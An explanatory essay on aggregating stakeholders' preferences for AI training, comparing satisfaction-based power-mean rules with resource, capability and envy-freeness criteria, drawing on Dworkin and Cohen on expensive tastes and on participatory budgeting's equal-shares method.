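# Resources, capabilities and envy-freeness as alternatives to reported satisfaction in aggregating preferences for AI training

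## What goes wrong when an AI system is trained on reported satisfaction?

Preference aggregation is the step in AI training where the developer combines many people's wishes into one objective. People disagree about how a language model should write, what it should refuse and whose interests it should favour, so the developer needs a rule for settling these disagreements. The people or groups whose wishes count under the rule are called stakeholders. Most rules that researchers have proposed start from satisfaction, a number for how well an outcome meets a stakeholder's wishes. Stakeholders report this number directly, or the developer estimates it from their feedback. The rule then adds up the numbers or makes them more equal.

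Rules that favour the least satisfied give more to people whose wishes take a lot of resources to meet, and they reward people who understate their satisfaction. Both problems follow from the same short calculation.

### From feedback to a number for each stakeholder

Developers usually train language models on human judgement by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose steps Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, sets out for readers outside the field. A person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. The method asks for choices because people find it hard to put a meaningful score on a paragraph and easy to say which of two they prefer. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a score $r$. The fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability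 of preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

If two responses' scores differ by 1 point, the person picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3 points, about 95%. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. A penalty discourages the model from moving far from its earlier behaviour, because the reward model's scores become unreliable for responses very different from those that people compared.

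These steps don't record who preferred what. Standard practice pools everyone's choices, and Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that pooling largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile people's differing preferences. In effect, pooling answers that question without anyone having chosen the answer. Rawat points out that the pooled score reflects whom the developer happened to sample and which loss function they used to fit it.

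Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give a small example of how this goes wrong. Half of the population values three responses, X, Y and Z, at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. When the developer pools everyone's choices between pairs of responses, every pair is tied, so the data gives no basis for the reward model to score Y, the compromise, highest. The model may score X or Z highest by chance, which would leave half of the population with a response they value at 0.

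Their remedy is to record which party made each comparison, where a party may be one person or a group represented by several people. Each party $m$ gets its own reward function $R_m$. A party's satisfaction with a policy (the rule by which a trained system picks its responses) is the average of $R_m$ over incoming prompts and the policy's responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a similar measure, but set zero at how well a coin toss between the two options would do for a person.

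### The power mean

With one number per stakeholder in hand, the developer has to combine them. The family of rules that recurs across this literature is the power mean, here for $n$ stakeholders with positive satisfactions $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and an exponent $p$ of at most 1:

$$M_p(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p=1$ the power mean is the ordinary mean, and maximising it is the utilitarian rule. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean $(u_1u_2\cdots u_n)^{1/n}$, which economists call Nash welfare. As $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum, and maximising that is the maximin, or egalitarian, rule. Lowering $p$ makes the result depend more on whoever has least. For two people with satisfactions of 2 and 8, the ordinary mean is 5, the geometric mean is 4, the mean at $p=-1$ is 3.2, and the minimum is 2.

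Of the responses X, Y and Z, Y ranks highest under both the geometric mean and maximin. Under the ordinary mean, all three tie at ½.

The power mean family is popular for reasons beyond convenience. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) start from three conditions: everyone counts alike, an outcome that everyone prefers ranks higher, and the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on which other outcomes are available. They report that, with some technical conditions added, every rule that meets these conditions is a power mean.

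Researchers have built training methods on the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian objectives. Zhong and colleagues analyse all three within one framework and prove bounds on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) learn a mixture of reward models from people whose group membership is unknown, then train for the worst-served group. They tested the method on GPT-2 and, at larger scale, on Tulu2-7B. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way of mixing preferences that takes less compute, describes two practical drawbacks of this maximin approach. Training becomes unstable when objectives compete, and the developer has to train several reward models instead of one.

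Somebody still has to choose the power mean's exponent, $p$. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) shows that one can infer $p$ from a policy maker's past decisions, even noisy ones, but this helps only where such a record exists. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025), which covers training policies for many stakeholders at once, shows that small changes in $p$ can lead to very different policies. It proposes giving decision-makers a short menu of policies that together cover the whole range of exponents. It also separates two easily confused versions of the objective. The developer can take the power mean across people within each run of the system and then average over runs, or average each person's satisfaction over runs and then take the power mean across people. Under maximin, a system that pleases one person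 in one run and the other in the next does badly on the first version and well on the second.

### What the numbers have to mean

A power mean is only as good as the comparisons between people that go into it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer tabulate which exponents make sense given what one can compare, and their result, put into words, is this:

| What one can compare across people | Exponents that remain |
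|---|---|
| Nothing | None (Arrow's impossibility theorem) |
| Gains and losses, but not levels | $p=1$ |
| Levels, but not the size of gains | Maximin |
| Levels and gains | $p=1$ and maximin |
| Ratios, measured from a common zero | Every $p$ |

(Wherever maximin survives, so does its mirror image, which maximises the satisfaction of the best-off person and which nobody proposes for training.)

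The exponents strictly between maximin and the ordinary mean therefore have the strictest requirement, which is that statements such as "Bob is twice as satisfied as Alice" have a definite meaning. The geometric mean requires somewhat less than its row suggests. Each person's scale needs a meaningful zero, but people need not share a unit, because doubling all of one person's numbers doubles the product for every outcome and leaves the ranking unchanged.

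Choices between pairs of responses reveal the gaps between a person's scores but not their level, because any constant added to all of the scores cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Zhong and colleagues fix the constant by assumption and acknowledge that a different one may lead to a different best policy. For example, if one policy gives two people satisfactions of 1 and 4, and another gives them 2 and 2.5, the geometric mean favours the second policy, because the product of its scores is 5 and the first policy's is 4. Adding 10 to every score changes none of anyone's choices between responses, but the products become 154 for the first policy and 150 for the second, so the geometric mean now favours the first.

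People's satisfaction scales may differ in their unit as well as their zero point. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) observe in *Policy Aggregation* that doubling one person's reward function does not change which policy is best for her, but may change which policy maximises the sum of everyone's rewards. Her behaviour cannot show which of the two functions is hers. Asking everyone to answer on the same scale does not solve the problem. Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that people fit their satisfaction into a fixed range when they report it, but stress that this does not make the reports comparable.

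### Twelve units between two people

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the numbers do mean what the formula needs. A developer has 12 units of training effort to divide between two stakeholders, A and B. A's satisfaction equals the units that she gets. B's satisfaction is a third of his. B thus has an expensive taste, a preference that needs more resources than other people's to reach the same satisfaction. Every exponent gives a different division:

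| Exponent | A's units | B's units | A's satisfaction | B's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| $p=-1$ | 4.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| $p=0$ | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| $p=1/2$ | 9 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| $p=1$ | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The general rule takes three lines. Let A get $a$ units and B get $b$, and let B need $c$ times as much as A, so that his satisfaction is $b/c$. For $p$ below 1 and different from 0, maximising the power mean comes to the same thing as maximising $\left(a^p+(b/c)^p\right)/p$ with the total held fixed. At the best division a little more effort must add equally much on either side, which means

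$$a^{\,p-1}=c^{-p}\,b^{\,p-1}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{b}{a}=c^{\,p/(p-1)}.$$

At $p=0$ the objective is $\ln a+\ln b-\ln c$. The term $\ln c$ is a constant, so A and B get equal units however many B's wishes require.

The exponent $p/(p-1)$ is positive when $p$ is below 0 and negative when $p$ is between 0 and 1, so a person with expensive tastes gets extra resources only when $p$ is below 0. B gets less satisfaction from each unit, which is a reason to give it to A, but he is also further behind, which is a reason to give it to him. The second reason is stronger when $p$ is below 0, the first is stronger when $p$ is between 0 and 1, and they cancel at $p=0$. Whether B ought to have the extra units is a separate question. A person may need more because of an illness or because of a fondness for rare wines, and the formula does not distinguish the two.

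The threshold at 0 depends on the form of the disadvantage. B's disadvantage is proportional, because each unit gives B a third as much satisfaction as it gives A. If a stakeholder were like A except that the first 2 units did nothing for her, her satisfaction would be $a-2$. The geometric mean would then be largest where $a-2=b$, which gives her 7 units and her neighbour 5. Stakeholders with this kind of disadvantage therefore receive extra resources even at $p=0$.

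### Why it pays to look dissatisfied

The developer knows only the satisfaction that A reports, so A can use strategic understatement, which means reporting less satisfaction, or less support, than one has in order to get more. If A reports a third of what she feels, she appears identical to B, and maximin gives them 6 units each. Her real satisfaction doubles from 3 to 6, and his drops from 3 to 2. Both report 2, so an auditor who checked the reports would find them equally satisfied.

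A could do this without a questionnaire. In an RLHF pipeline, she could choose less consistently. If she would honestly pick one response 95% of the time but instead picks it 73% of the time, the fitted gap between the two responses shrinks from 3 points to 1. If she shrinks every gap by the same factor, and the developer measures satisfaction from the coin-toss baseline of Wojtowicz and colleagues, her estimated satisfaction with any given system falls to a third. She would need patience and a fair amount of knowledge about the method, which is perhaps more plausible for an organised group than for a single annotator.

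An expensive taste gets someone a larger share only when $p$ is below 0, and the same is true of pretending to have one, because the formula treats true and false reports alike. At $p=-1$, A goes from 4.4 units to 6 by falsely claiming the expensive taste. At $p=0$ the lie changes nothing, and above 0 it leaves her with less. At $p=1/2$, for example, she drops from 9 units to 6. Above 0, people gain by exaggerating their satisfaction instead. If B triples his reported satisfaction at $p=1/2$, he goes from 3 units to 6, and under the ordinary mean he can take all 12 by reporting slightly more than three times his real satisfaction. Wojtowicz and colleagues, who work mainly with weighted sums, are concerned with this kind of exaggeration. One of their remedies is to ignore the size of people's reports and count only which option each person favours on each question.

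If A and B both report a third of their true satisfaction under maximin, the division goes back to 3 and 9. Neither has gained, but if only one of them switched to reporting honestly, that person would get less. Zhong and colleagues assume that people don't give feedback strategically, and cite later proofs that procedures like theirs can be manipulated.

Dividing each person's reported satisfaction by its maximum stops anyone from gaining by scaling their numbers up or down. If A's satisfaction can run from 0 to 12 and B's from 0 to 4, the two become identical after rescaling, and a power mean with any exponent below 1 gives each person 6 units. Alamdari and colleagues use such a rescaling, though for voting rules that ignore the scale anyway. With a power mean, rescaling makes someone who cares intensely about an outcome count the same as someone who barely minds. Some lies also still work,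 because if A claims that her first 2 units do nothing for her, maximin on the rescaled numbers gives her about 6.5 units instead of 6.

### Where effort does not come in units

Divisible effort is a simplification, and the closest published case is the budget for human labels. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer whose budget covers human labels for only some of the comparisons in a training set, and who has an AI system guess the rest. The method scores how accurately the resulting labels represent each person, combines the scores in a power-type objective, and repeatedly spends the next query where it raises that objective most. The value of a query is roughly the expected gain in accuracy, times the person's weight, times the person's current score raised to the objective's exponent minus one. The first and last factors are the two opposing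 effects on B's share. The paper proves that with a sufficiently negative exponent, the division becomes the maximin one.

In their tests with an exponent of −5 and double weight for a designated group, human labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between training only on AI guesses and training only on correct labels. Dividing effort by a power mean is therefore feasible, at least with simulated people. But the setup lacks the features that cause trouble for A and B. Badly represented people are on average easier to help, because each query corrects more when errors are large. The budget is also divided using other AI models' predictions, made before anyone has answered, so no one can shift it with a false answer.

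Most multi-party training differs from the example even more, because it produces a shared model, a single system that behaves the same way for every stakeholder, so there is nothing to divide among them. Wojtowicz and colleagues summarise such a model's behaviour as a list of numbers, called its impact, and each person's welfare depends on those numbers and on what that person cares about. Choosing the behaviour therefore determines everyone's satisfaction at once, and satisfying one person's expensive taste reduces the satisfaction of others. The example's exact figures of 3 and 9 do not carry over to this setting, but the incentive to under-report satisfaction does. With two stakeholders, and ties aside, a person who scales down her reports under maximin never gets a behaviour she likes less, and often gets one she likes more.

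The picture of divided effort fits better when a system is personalised, giving different stakeholders different outputs or behaviour, because effort that goes into A's version can't also go into B's. Much of the literature sets this case aside. Zhong and colleagues want a single policy for all parties, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a taxonomy of the field, treats individual personalisation as related to its subject but outside its core categories.

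### Three replacements and how to judge them

A resource criterion measures what the developer spends on each person. This can be a share, which divides the cost of each chosen item equally among its supporters, or a resource equivalent, which is the size of a standard bundle that would leave the person as well off as they are now. A capability criterion measures what each person is able to do or be, whether or not they choose it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) takes this approach by rewarding an AI agent for the power that humans hold. Envy-freeness requires that no one prefer what another person received to what they received.

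Each criterion is tested on whether an expensive taste still brings its owner more than others get, and on whether people can still gain by misreporting. A rule under which no one can gain by misreporting is called strategyproof. A developer could pass both tests by ignoring what A and B report and giving them 6 units each. So it also matters how much a criterion limits expressiveness, the range of differences between people's preferences that can change the outcome.

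## Should people whose wishes cost more to satisfy receive more?

Maximin gave B 9 of the 12 units of effort. Most people would approve if he were blind and the units went to describing images for him, but would object if he had acquired a taste for rare wines. Political philosophers have argued about such cases since the early 1980s, in a debate over what egalitarians should equalize. They usually use the term "welfare" for either enjoyment or the fulfilment of a person's preferences, which is roughly what developers try to estimate as satisfaction.

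### The argument against equal welfare

The legal philosopher Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, imagines a wealthy man drawing up his will. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, and the others are a poet with humble needs, a would-be politician, and a sculptor who works in costly materials. To make them equal in welfare, he has to leave them unequal sums. Leaving extra money seems right for the blind child and wrong for the playboy, with the politician and the sculptor somewhere in between.

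Dworkin grants that equal welfare has an immediate appeal, but he doubts that any kind of welfare matters equally to everyone. People want money for what it does for their lives, so equalising money seems to equalise the means rather than the end. Yet two scholars may both value creative work, and one may be willing to give up far more pleasure for it than the other. Making them equal in enjoyment leaves them unequal in something that at least one of them cares about more.

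He argues against measuring welfare by asking people how successful their lives are as a whole. In his example, Jack and Jill have the same health, resources and daily enjoyment. Jack rates his life highly because he thinks any busy, engaged life is valuable, while Jill has much higher standards and rates hers low. Nobody would move money from Jack to Jill for that reason, since they differ in their beliefs about life and hardly at all in the lives they lead. He argues that what matters is how much each of them can *reasonably* regret. Jill can reasonably regret not having her fair share of resources, but not her lack of supernatural powers or of someone else's unfairly large share. So we need to know what a fair share is before we can measure the welfare that was supposed to determine it.

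This argument applies to satisfaction scores with little change. If one person rates a model 9 and another rates it 4, the model may be serving them equally well, and the gap may reflect only their different standards.

Dworkin's best-known example is Louis, who needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare (Cohen 1989, *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*). Louis deliberately cultivated these tastes, and equal welfare would require everyone else to pay for them. *The Resources of Liberal Equality* (Clayton 2000) gives the usual intuition that an egalitarian need not blame Louis for cultivating his tastes, but would not make other people cover the cost.

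### An auction and an insurance market

Dworkin's alternative is to make people equal in resources. He imagines shipwreck survivors who divide an island's goods by auction. Everyone starts with the same number of shells to spend, and the auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells and nobody wants to change their bids. The outcome is envy-free, or in his words passes the envy test, because anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it with their own shells.

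The envy test alone would be too weak. If everyone received an identical crate of goods, nobody would envy anybody, not even someone who disliked everything in it. Clayton notes that Dworkin treats the test as necessary for equality but not sufficient. The auction lets people's wishes influence what goes into each bundle and what it costs. In Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, Brown and Green explain this cost as an opportunity cost, meaning that the price of a thing reflects what other people give up when one person takes it.

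Suppose three people on an island each have 100 shells to bid on 10 bottles of claret and 20 loaves of bread. If only Louis wants claret and the other two want only bread, he gets all 10 bottles and they get 10 loaves each. If one of the bread eaters switches to claret, its price doubles. The two claret drinkers now get 5 bottles each, and the remaining bread eater gets all 20 loaves. Louis's taste is now twice as expensive, although he hasn't changed. He can spend his equal share on claret, but the auction gives him nothing extra to cover the higher price.

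People also leave the auction with unequal bodies and talents, which no one can sell and redistribute. Brown and Green point out that people with poor health, or with skills in little demand, will come to envy what others can earn, so the envy test will fail. Dworkin does not auction people's labour along with the goods because he thinks talented people would be enslaved by the high price of their own time. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) disputes this and finds no egalitarian justification for the remaining inequality between the talented and the untalented.

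His remedy is hypothetical insurance. He imagines people with equal wealth who know their ambitions and how common each disability is, but not whether they will have it themselves, and asks how much cover they would buy on average. People who have the disability then receive that amount, and everyone's premiums pay for it. The same method sets the compensation for people whose talents earn them little.

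The method can be applied to training effort. Suppose ten stakeholders have 6 units each, and one of them will turn out to be blind and need 2 units of image descriptions to make the system as useful to her as it is to the others. If each contributes a premium of 0.2 units, the pool covers the 2 units, and all ten have 5.8 units left for their own purposes. Now suppose instead that one of the ten will turn out to speak a language in which everything takes three times the effort. Full cover would take one unit from each person and leave everyone with the equivalent of 5. Without cover, nine people would have 6 and the tenth would have the equivalent of 2.

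How much cover people would buy depends on how cautious they are. Suppose a person maximises the expected value of $u^p/p$, where $u$ is what her units are worth to her and a lower $p$ means more caution. If the premiums exactly cover the payouts, her choice matches a power mean with exponent $p$, in that the ratio of her units with the costly language to her units without it equals the ratio of B's units to A's. At $p=-1$, the speaker of the costly language would receive 9.7 units and everyone else 5.6. At $p=0$, where the buyer maximises the expected logarithm of $u$, she buys no cover against the language but full cover against blindness, because blindness in this example costs a fixed amount.

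Hypothetical insurance can therefore give the same divisions as a power mean, but it differs in which disadvantages people may claim for. Dworkin's buyers can't claim for expensive tastes. They already know their tastes when they choose their cover, so there is no risk to insure. They need to know their tastes to choose cover at all, since someone who doesn't know whether she wants to paint or to sing can't say what her eyesight is worth to her.

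This rests on a distinction between a person and their circumstances. In the passages Cohen quotes, Dworkin assigns to the person the convictions that define what a successful life would be, and to the circumstances whatever helps or hinders that success. On this view, a taste is part of what someone is trying to achieve, while a need is the lack of a means to achieve it. Dworkin makes one exception, counting a craving as a handicap if the person wishes to be rid of it because it interferes with the rest of his life.

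### Choice and luck

Cohen also refuses to pay for Louis's claret, but his reason is that Louis chose to develop the taste. He compares Paul, who loves photography, with Fred, who loves fishing. Fishing is cheap and photography is expensive, so Fred can easily afford his hobby and Paul can't. Their situation passes the envy test, because Paul could go fishing as readily as Fred does. Cohen would still subsidise Paul's photography, because Paul hates fishing and can't help hating it. He thinks egalitarians should remove the effects of brute luck, which is luck that doesn't result from a gamble or risk the person could have avoided.

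His other objection concerns a man who can move his arms better than most people, but whose muscles hurt badly afterwards unless he takes an expensive medicine. Egalitarians would surely buy him the medicine. Yet he lacks no power that other people have, unless "being able to avoid pain" counts as a power, and counting it would mean compensating for low welfare under another name. People who feel the cold more than others, and need heavier sweaters and more fuel, are in a similar position. Most of us would say that they need the heating, but under equal resources it counts as an expensive taste.

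Cohen therefore distinguishes disadvantages that a person could have avoided, or could now overcome, from those he could not, rather than distinguishing tastes from needs. Each group includes some tastes and some disabilities. On this view, a person who recklessly let his abilities go to waste has no better claim than Louis.

The philosopher Richard Arneson had proposed something close to this, which he called equal opportunity for welfare. His principle compensates people whose welfare is low through no choice of their own, but not people who gambled their welfare away or gave it up for an ideal. Cohen objects that it considers only welfare. Egalitarians would not take away the wheelchair of Dickens's Tiny Tim, even though he is so cheerful that he has abundant opportunity for happiness. Cohen prefers "equal access to advantage", where advantage includes both resources and welfare. He admits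 that he can't say systematically what counts as an advantage or how to compare different people's totals, and a developer would need to know both to train on his principle.

Much of this dispute concerns people who choose expensive tastes. In *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, Kaplow (2006) asks why anyone would. The choice is irrational on its face, so the worry about it may be misplaced. The division between A and B supports him, even under maximin, the rule that gives the most to people with expensive tastes. If A really acquires B's taste, her satisfaction falls from 3 to 2 even though she receives more units, whereas pretending to have the taste doubled her satisfaction. A developer therefore has more reason to worry about feigned tastes than about cultivated ones. Louis may still have had a reason to cultivate his, if he thought a life with claret was better and did not much care about his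 satisfaction score.

### Is an expensive taste bad luck?

Dworkin answered Cohen in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), the book Clayton reviews. One of his replies is that nobody fully chooses their tastes. Louis cultivated his because of some deeper conviction about how to live, and he did not choose that conviction. If people deserve compensation for whatever they did not choose, everyone with an expensive taste deserves it, and the principle amounts to equal welfare. Cohen had already written in 1989 that choices are more or less genuine, depending for instance on how much the person knew, and that compensation should vary accordingly. That seems to meet the objection in theory, although someone has to estimate how genuine each choice was.

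Dworkin's main reply is that it doesn't matter whether people chose their tastes, because they identify with most of them. Someone who finds Mozart more intriguing than hip-hop would sound bizarre if he asked his fellow citizens to compensate him for the misfortune of thinking so. Dworkin makes an exception for tastes that people disown. His example is a person who can't bear tap water, sees no good reason for the aversion and would gladly be rid of it.

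Clayton develops a test from these remarks. People may claim to be worse off than others only on grounds they accept when they judge their own lives. He imagines David and Michael, who are equally well placed and both love football. Michael then acquires a taste for cricket, which costs more, and his welfare declines, but he welcomes the change and thinks his life is now more successful than David's. It would be odd to take money from David to compensate Michael for what Michael regards as good luck.

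Cohen answers this too, arguing that a person with an expensive taste in music usually regrets its price, not the taste. He can take full responsibility for loving that music and still call it bad luck that the music costs so much. Paul would happily keep his own taste and pay Fred's prices. Dworkin replies that prices come from other people's preferences, which help determine what it is fair for Paul to have.

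According to Knight's *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (2009), Cohen later came to hold that even a chosen expensive taste deserves compensation if it rests on a judgement of value, because it is unreasonable to expect people not to develop such tastes. On that view, Louis might get his claret, provided he took it up because he judged it worth appreciating. Cohen thus came to treat the conviction behind a taste as a reason to help people with its cost, while Dworkin treats it as a reason to let them bear that cost themselves.

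Clayton's test works well against Michael's claim for more, because Michael thinks that his life has improved. It works less well against Paul's, because Paul can't take photographs at all and may well think that his life is going worse than Fred's by standards he sincerely holds, such as being able to do what one cares about. It is still unclear whether the price of photography is part of a fair background or bad luck. The auction can't settle this, because it is based on the assumption that people should pay what their wishes cost others.

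### Four stakeholders of an AI system

Four hypothetical people have wishes that are expensive for a developer to meet. The first wants flawless metrical verse, the second speaks a language that is costly to support, the third is blind and needs image descriptions, and the fourth is a labeller who rejects nearly everything the system produces. The table shows which of them would get more than an equal share of effort.

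| Stakeholder | Equal satisfaction (maximin) | Equal resources, with insurance | Equal opportunity for welfare | Equal access to advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants metrical verse | Yes | No | If she did not choose the taste | If she did not choose it, or (on the later view) if she judges verse worth it |
| Speaks a costly language | Yes | If she has no other language and people would insure against this | Yes, if her welfare suffers | Yes |
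| Is blind | If she reports less satisfaction | Yes, up to the average cover | If her opportunity for welfare is lower | Yes |
| Rejects nearly everything | Yes, probably the most | No, unless she disowns her gloom | If she is unhappy and can't help it | If she is unhappy and can't help it |

Whether the lover of verse resembles Louis or Paul depends on whether she deliberately cultivated her taste. Under equal resources, the developer doesn't need to know, because she gets 6 units either way and may use them all on a few good sonnets.

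The language case is harder to classify. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. Text in a language that was rare in the data used to build the token vocabulary tends to break into more tokens than its English translation, so the same answer requires more computation. If it takes three times as many tokens, an equal token budget buys a speaker of that language a third as much text. The developer could have lowered this ratio by choosing a different vocabulary, so it would be strange to attribute the whole extra cost to the speaker's taste.

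If she speaks no other language, she lacks a means that other users have, and Dworkin's insurance can apply. If she also speaks good English but prefers her first language because it matters to her, she identifies with the preference, and Dworkin would leave her to bear its cost. Cohen would help her in both cases. But under his 1989 rule, people who can overcome a disadvantage may ask for help with overcoming it, and may ask for compensation instead only if that is cheaper. So if she knows no English, and lessons cost less than serving her language, she could ask only for the lessons. Many speakers of small languages would find that insulting, for a reason close to Dworkin's point about identification.

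All of the philosophers would give the blind user her image descriptions if she is unhappy without them. If she is cheerful without them, maximin gives her nothing extra, and equal opportunity for welfare may not either. Cohen and Dworkin would still give her the descriptions, because they follow Amartya Sen in thinking that her claim does not depend on how happy she is. They may differ on the amount, since Dworkin's insurance covers only what people would have bought.

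The developer sees the labeller's rejections only if it asks her to approve or reject single responses, since choices between pairs do not reveal the level of her scores. Her rejections may have several explanations. She may have high standards, like Jill, and be no worse served than anyone else. She may be gloomy by temperament, a case that Cohen put to Dworkin, who called it borderline and suggested asking whether people would have insured against it. Or she may have noticed that the system changes in her favour when she complains. Cohen's principle would require the developer to find out how she became so hard to please, and she would have the same reason to distort her answer as to distort her ratings.

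## How can resources be counted when everyone shares one model?

The lover of verse could use her 6 units on sonnets because the units were hers. In a shared model nobody has units of their own, because effort put into the model's verse benefits anyone who asks for a poem. To measure the resources the developer has devoted to one person, we need a rule for attributing a share of the total to that person.

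Cities have the same problem with parks and cycle lanes. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which public projects their city should fund from a fixed budget. The practice began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (Rey and Maly, 2023) surveys the large mathematical literature on participatory budgeting.

### Dividing a project's cost among its supporters

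Each voter usually submits an approval ballot, which lists the projects she would like the city to fund. Most researchers estimate her satisfaction from the ballot, either by counting how many of her projects win or by adding up what those projects cost. Maly, Rey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fairness in Participatory Budgeting via Equality of Resources* that neither estimate works. In Toulouse in 2019, the proposals included cycling infrastructure for 390,000 euros and birdhouses for 2,000 euros. Counting projects treats the two as equally valuable to their supporters, while adding up costs treats the first as 195 times as valuable. Costs also mislead when the same park would cost more in one neighbourhood than in another because of land prices. The city could ask voters directly how satisfied they would be, but that would be a lot of work for them, and their answers might not be comparable.

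What the city can measure is the money. Maly and colleagues therefore propose, following Dworkin, that it should put the same effort into each voter and leave satisfaction out of the calculation. They measure this effort by the voter's share, which divides the cost of each funded project equally among the people who approved it:

$$\text{share}_i(\pi)=\sum_{p\,\in\,\pi\cap A_i}\frac{c(p)}{n_p}$$

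Here $\pi$ is the set of funded projects, $A_i$ is the set that voter $i$ approved, $c(p)$ is the cost of project $p$, and $n_p$ is the number of voters who approved it. The share isn't an estimate of satisfaction, because a voter's share in a park falls when more people approve the park, although she may enjoy it just as much.

Their first example has four voters, a budget of 8 and three projects:

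| Project | Cost | Approved by | Cost per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | Voters 1 and 2 | 1 |
| R | 2 | Voter 4 | 2 |

The usual rule, called greedy approval, funds the projects with the most approvals first. It funds P and Q, which gives the voters shares of 3, 3, 2 and 0. If the city funds P and R instead, it spends the same amount and every voter has a share of 2.

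### Why a fair share is not always possible

With a budget $b$ and $n$ voters, an equal division would spend $b/n$ on each. Some voters approve so little that the city can't spend that much on them, so Maly and colleagues define a voter's fair share as

$$\text{fair share}_i=\min\left\{\frac{b}{n},\ \text{share}_i(A_i)\right\}$$

where the second term is the share she would have if the city funded everything on her ballot.

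Giving every voter their fair share can be impossible even with only two voters. If each wants a different project, both projects cost 1 and the budget is 1, then each voter's fair share is ½, but one gets 1 and the other gets nothing. Funding half of each project would solve this, but partial funding doesn't work in every case. Suppose three voters have a budget of 3 and there are two projects, P and Q, which cost 2 each. The first voter approves only P, the second approves both, and the third approves only Q. Half of any spending on P counts towards the second voter, so the first voter gets her fair share of 1 only if P gets 2. Q also needs 2 to give the third voter her fair share, which brings the total to 4 and exceeds the budget. The second voter would then get twice her fair share because she approves both projects.

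Finding out whether everyone can have a fair share can also be hard. Maly and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, and that any such method would also give quick solutions to many other problems that lack them. They prove it by translating one of those problems into a budget. Given a list of people and a list of three-person teams, the problem is to decide whether some $k$ of the teams together include everybody. Each team becomes a project that costs 1 and that only its members approve, so funding it gives each member a share of ⅓. The total budget is $k+1$. One extra project also costs 1, and has enough supporters of its own to bring the budget per voter down to ⅓ or less. The city has to fund this project because its supporters approve nothing else, which leaves $k$ for the teams' projects. Everyone can therefore have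 a fair share exactly when some $k$ teams together include everybody.

For these reasons, Maly and colleagues also define weaker requirements. Some of them concern groups. A group is entitled to a set of projects if all its members approve every project in the set and the group is large enough to pay for them out of equal portions of the budget:

$$\frac{\text{members of the group}}{n}\ \ge\ \frac{\text{cost of the projects}}{b}$$

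In the first example, voter 4 is a quarter of the electorate and R costs a quarter of the budget, so she is entitled to R on her own.

| Requirement | Is it always possible? | Is there a fast method? |
|---|---|---|
| Fair share: every voter gets hers | No | No (checking is NP-complete) |
| Fair share up to one project: every voter would reach hers if the city added one project of her choice | No | No (checking is NP-complete) |
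| Local fair share: adding any unfunded project would bring at least one of its supporters to her fair share | Yes | Yes |
| Extended justified share: in every entitled group, at least one member gets as large a share as the group's projects would give her | Yes | No, unless every NP-complete problem has one |
| Extended justified share up to one project | Yes | Yes |

### The method of equal shares

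The method of equal shares is a voting rule that meets both of the requirements that a fast method can always satisfy. It gives each voter $b/n$ of the budget to spend and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it together. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2020), which calls it Rule X, extended it from committee elections to projects with different costs. In that version, a project's supporters pay in proportion to the satisfaction they get from it, and anyone who can't afford her part pays whatever she has left. For each project, the rule calculates the price per unit of satisfaction at which these payments would cover the cost. It funds the project with the lowest such price, deducts the payments and repeats until no remaining project's supporters can afford it.

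The variant by Maly and colleagues replaces satisfaction with the share. If voter $i$ has already spent $\ell_i$, she pays

$$\min\left\{\frac{b}{n}-\ell_i,\ \ \alpha\cdot\frac{c(p)}{n_p}\right\}$$

towards project $p$, and the rule funds the project that needs the smallest $\alpha$. If all of a project's supporters can afford an equal split, $\alpha$ is exactly 1. The rule therefore treats all such projects as tied, and a lot depends on how one breaks the ties.

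In the first example, everyone starts with 2 and all three projects are tied at $\alpha=1$. If the project with the most supporters goes first, voters 1, 2 and 3 spend all their money on P, voter 4 buys R, and everyone has the same share. If Q goes first, voters 1 and 2 have only 1 left each. They and voter 3 can then raise only 4 of the 6 that P costs, so the city funds Q and R and leaves half its budget unspent. Voter 3 gets nothing, yet this outcome still satisfies local fair share, because adding P would give her a share of 2. The guarantee is fairly weak, since an unequal outcome can satisfy it even when a perfectly equal one exists.

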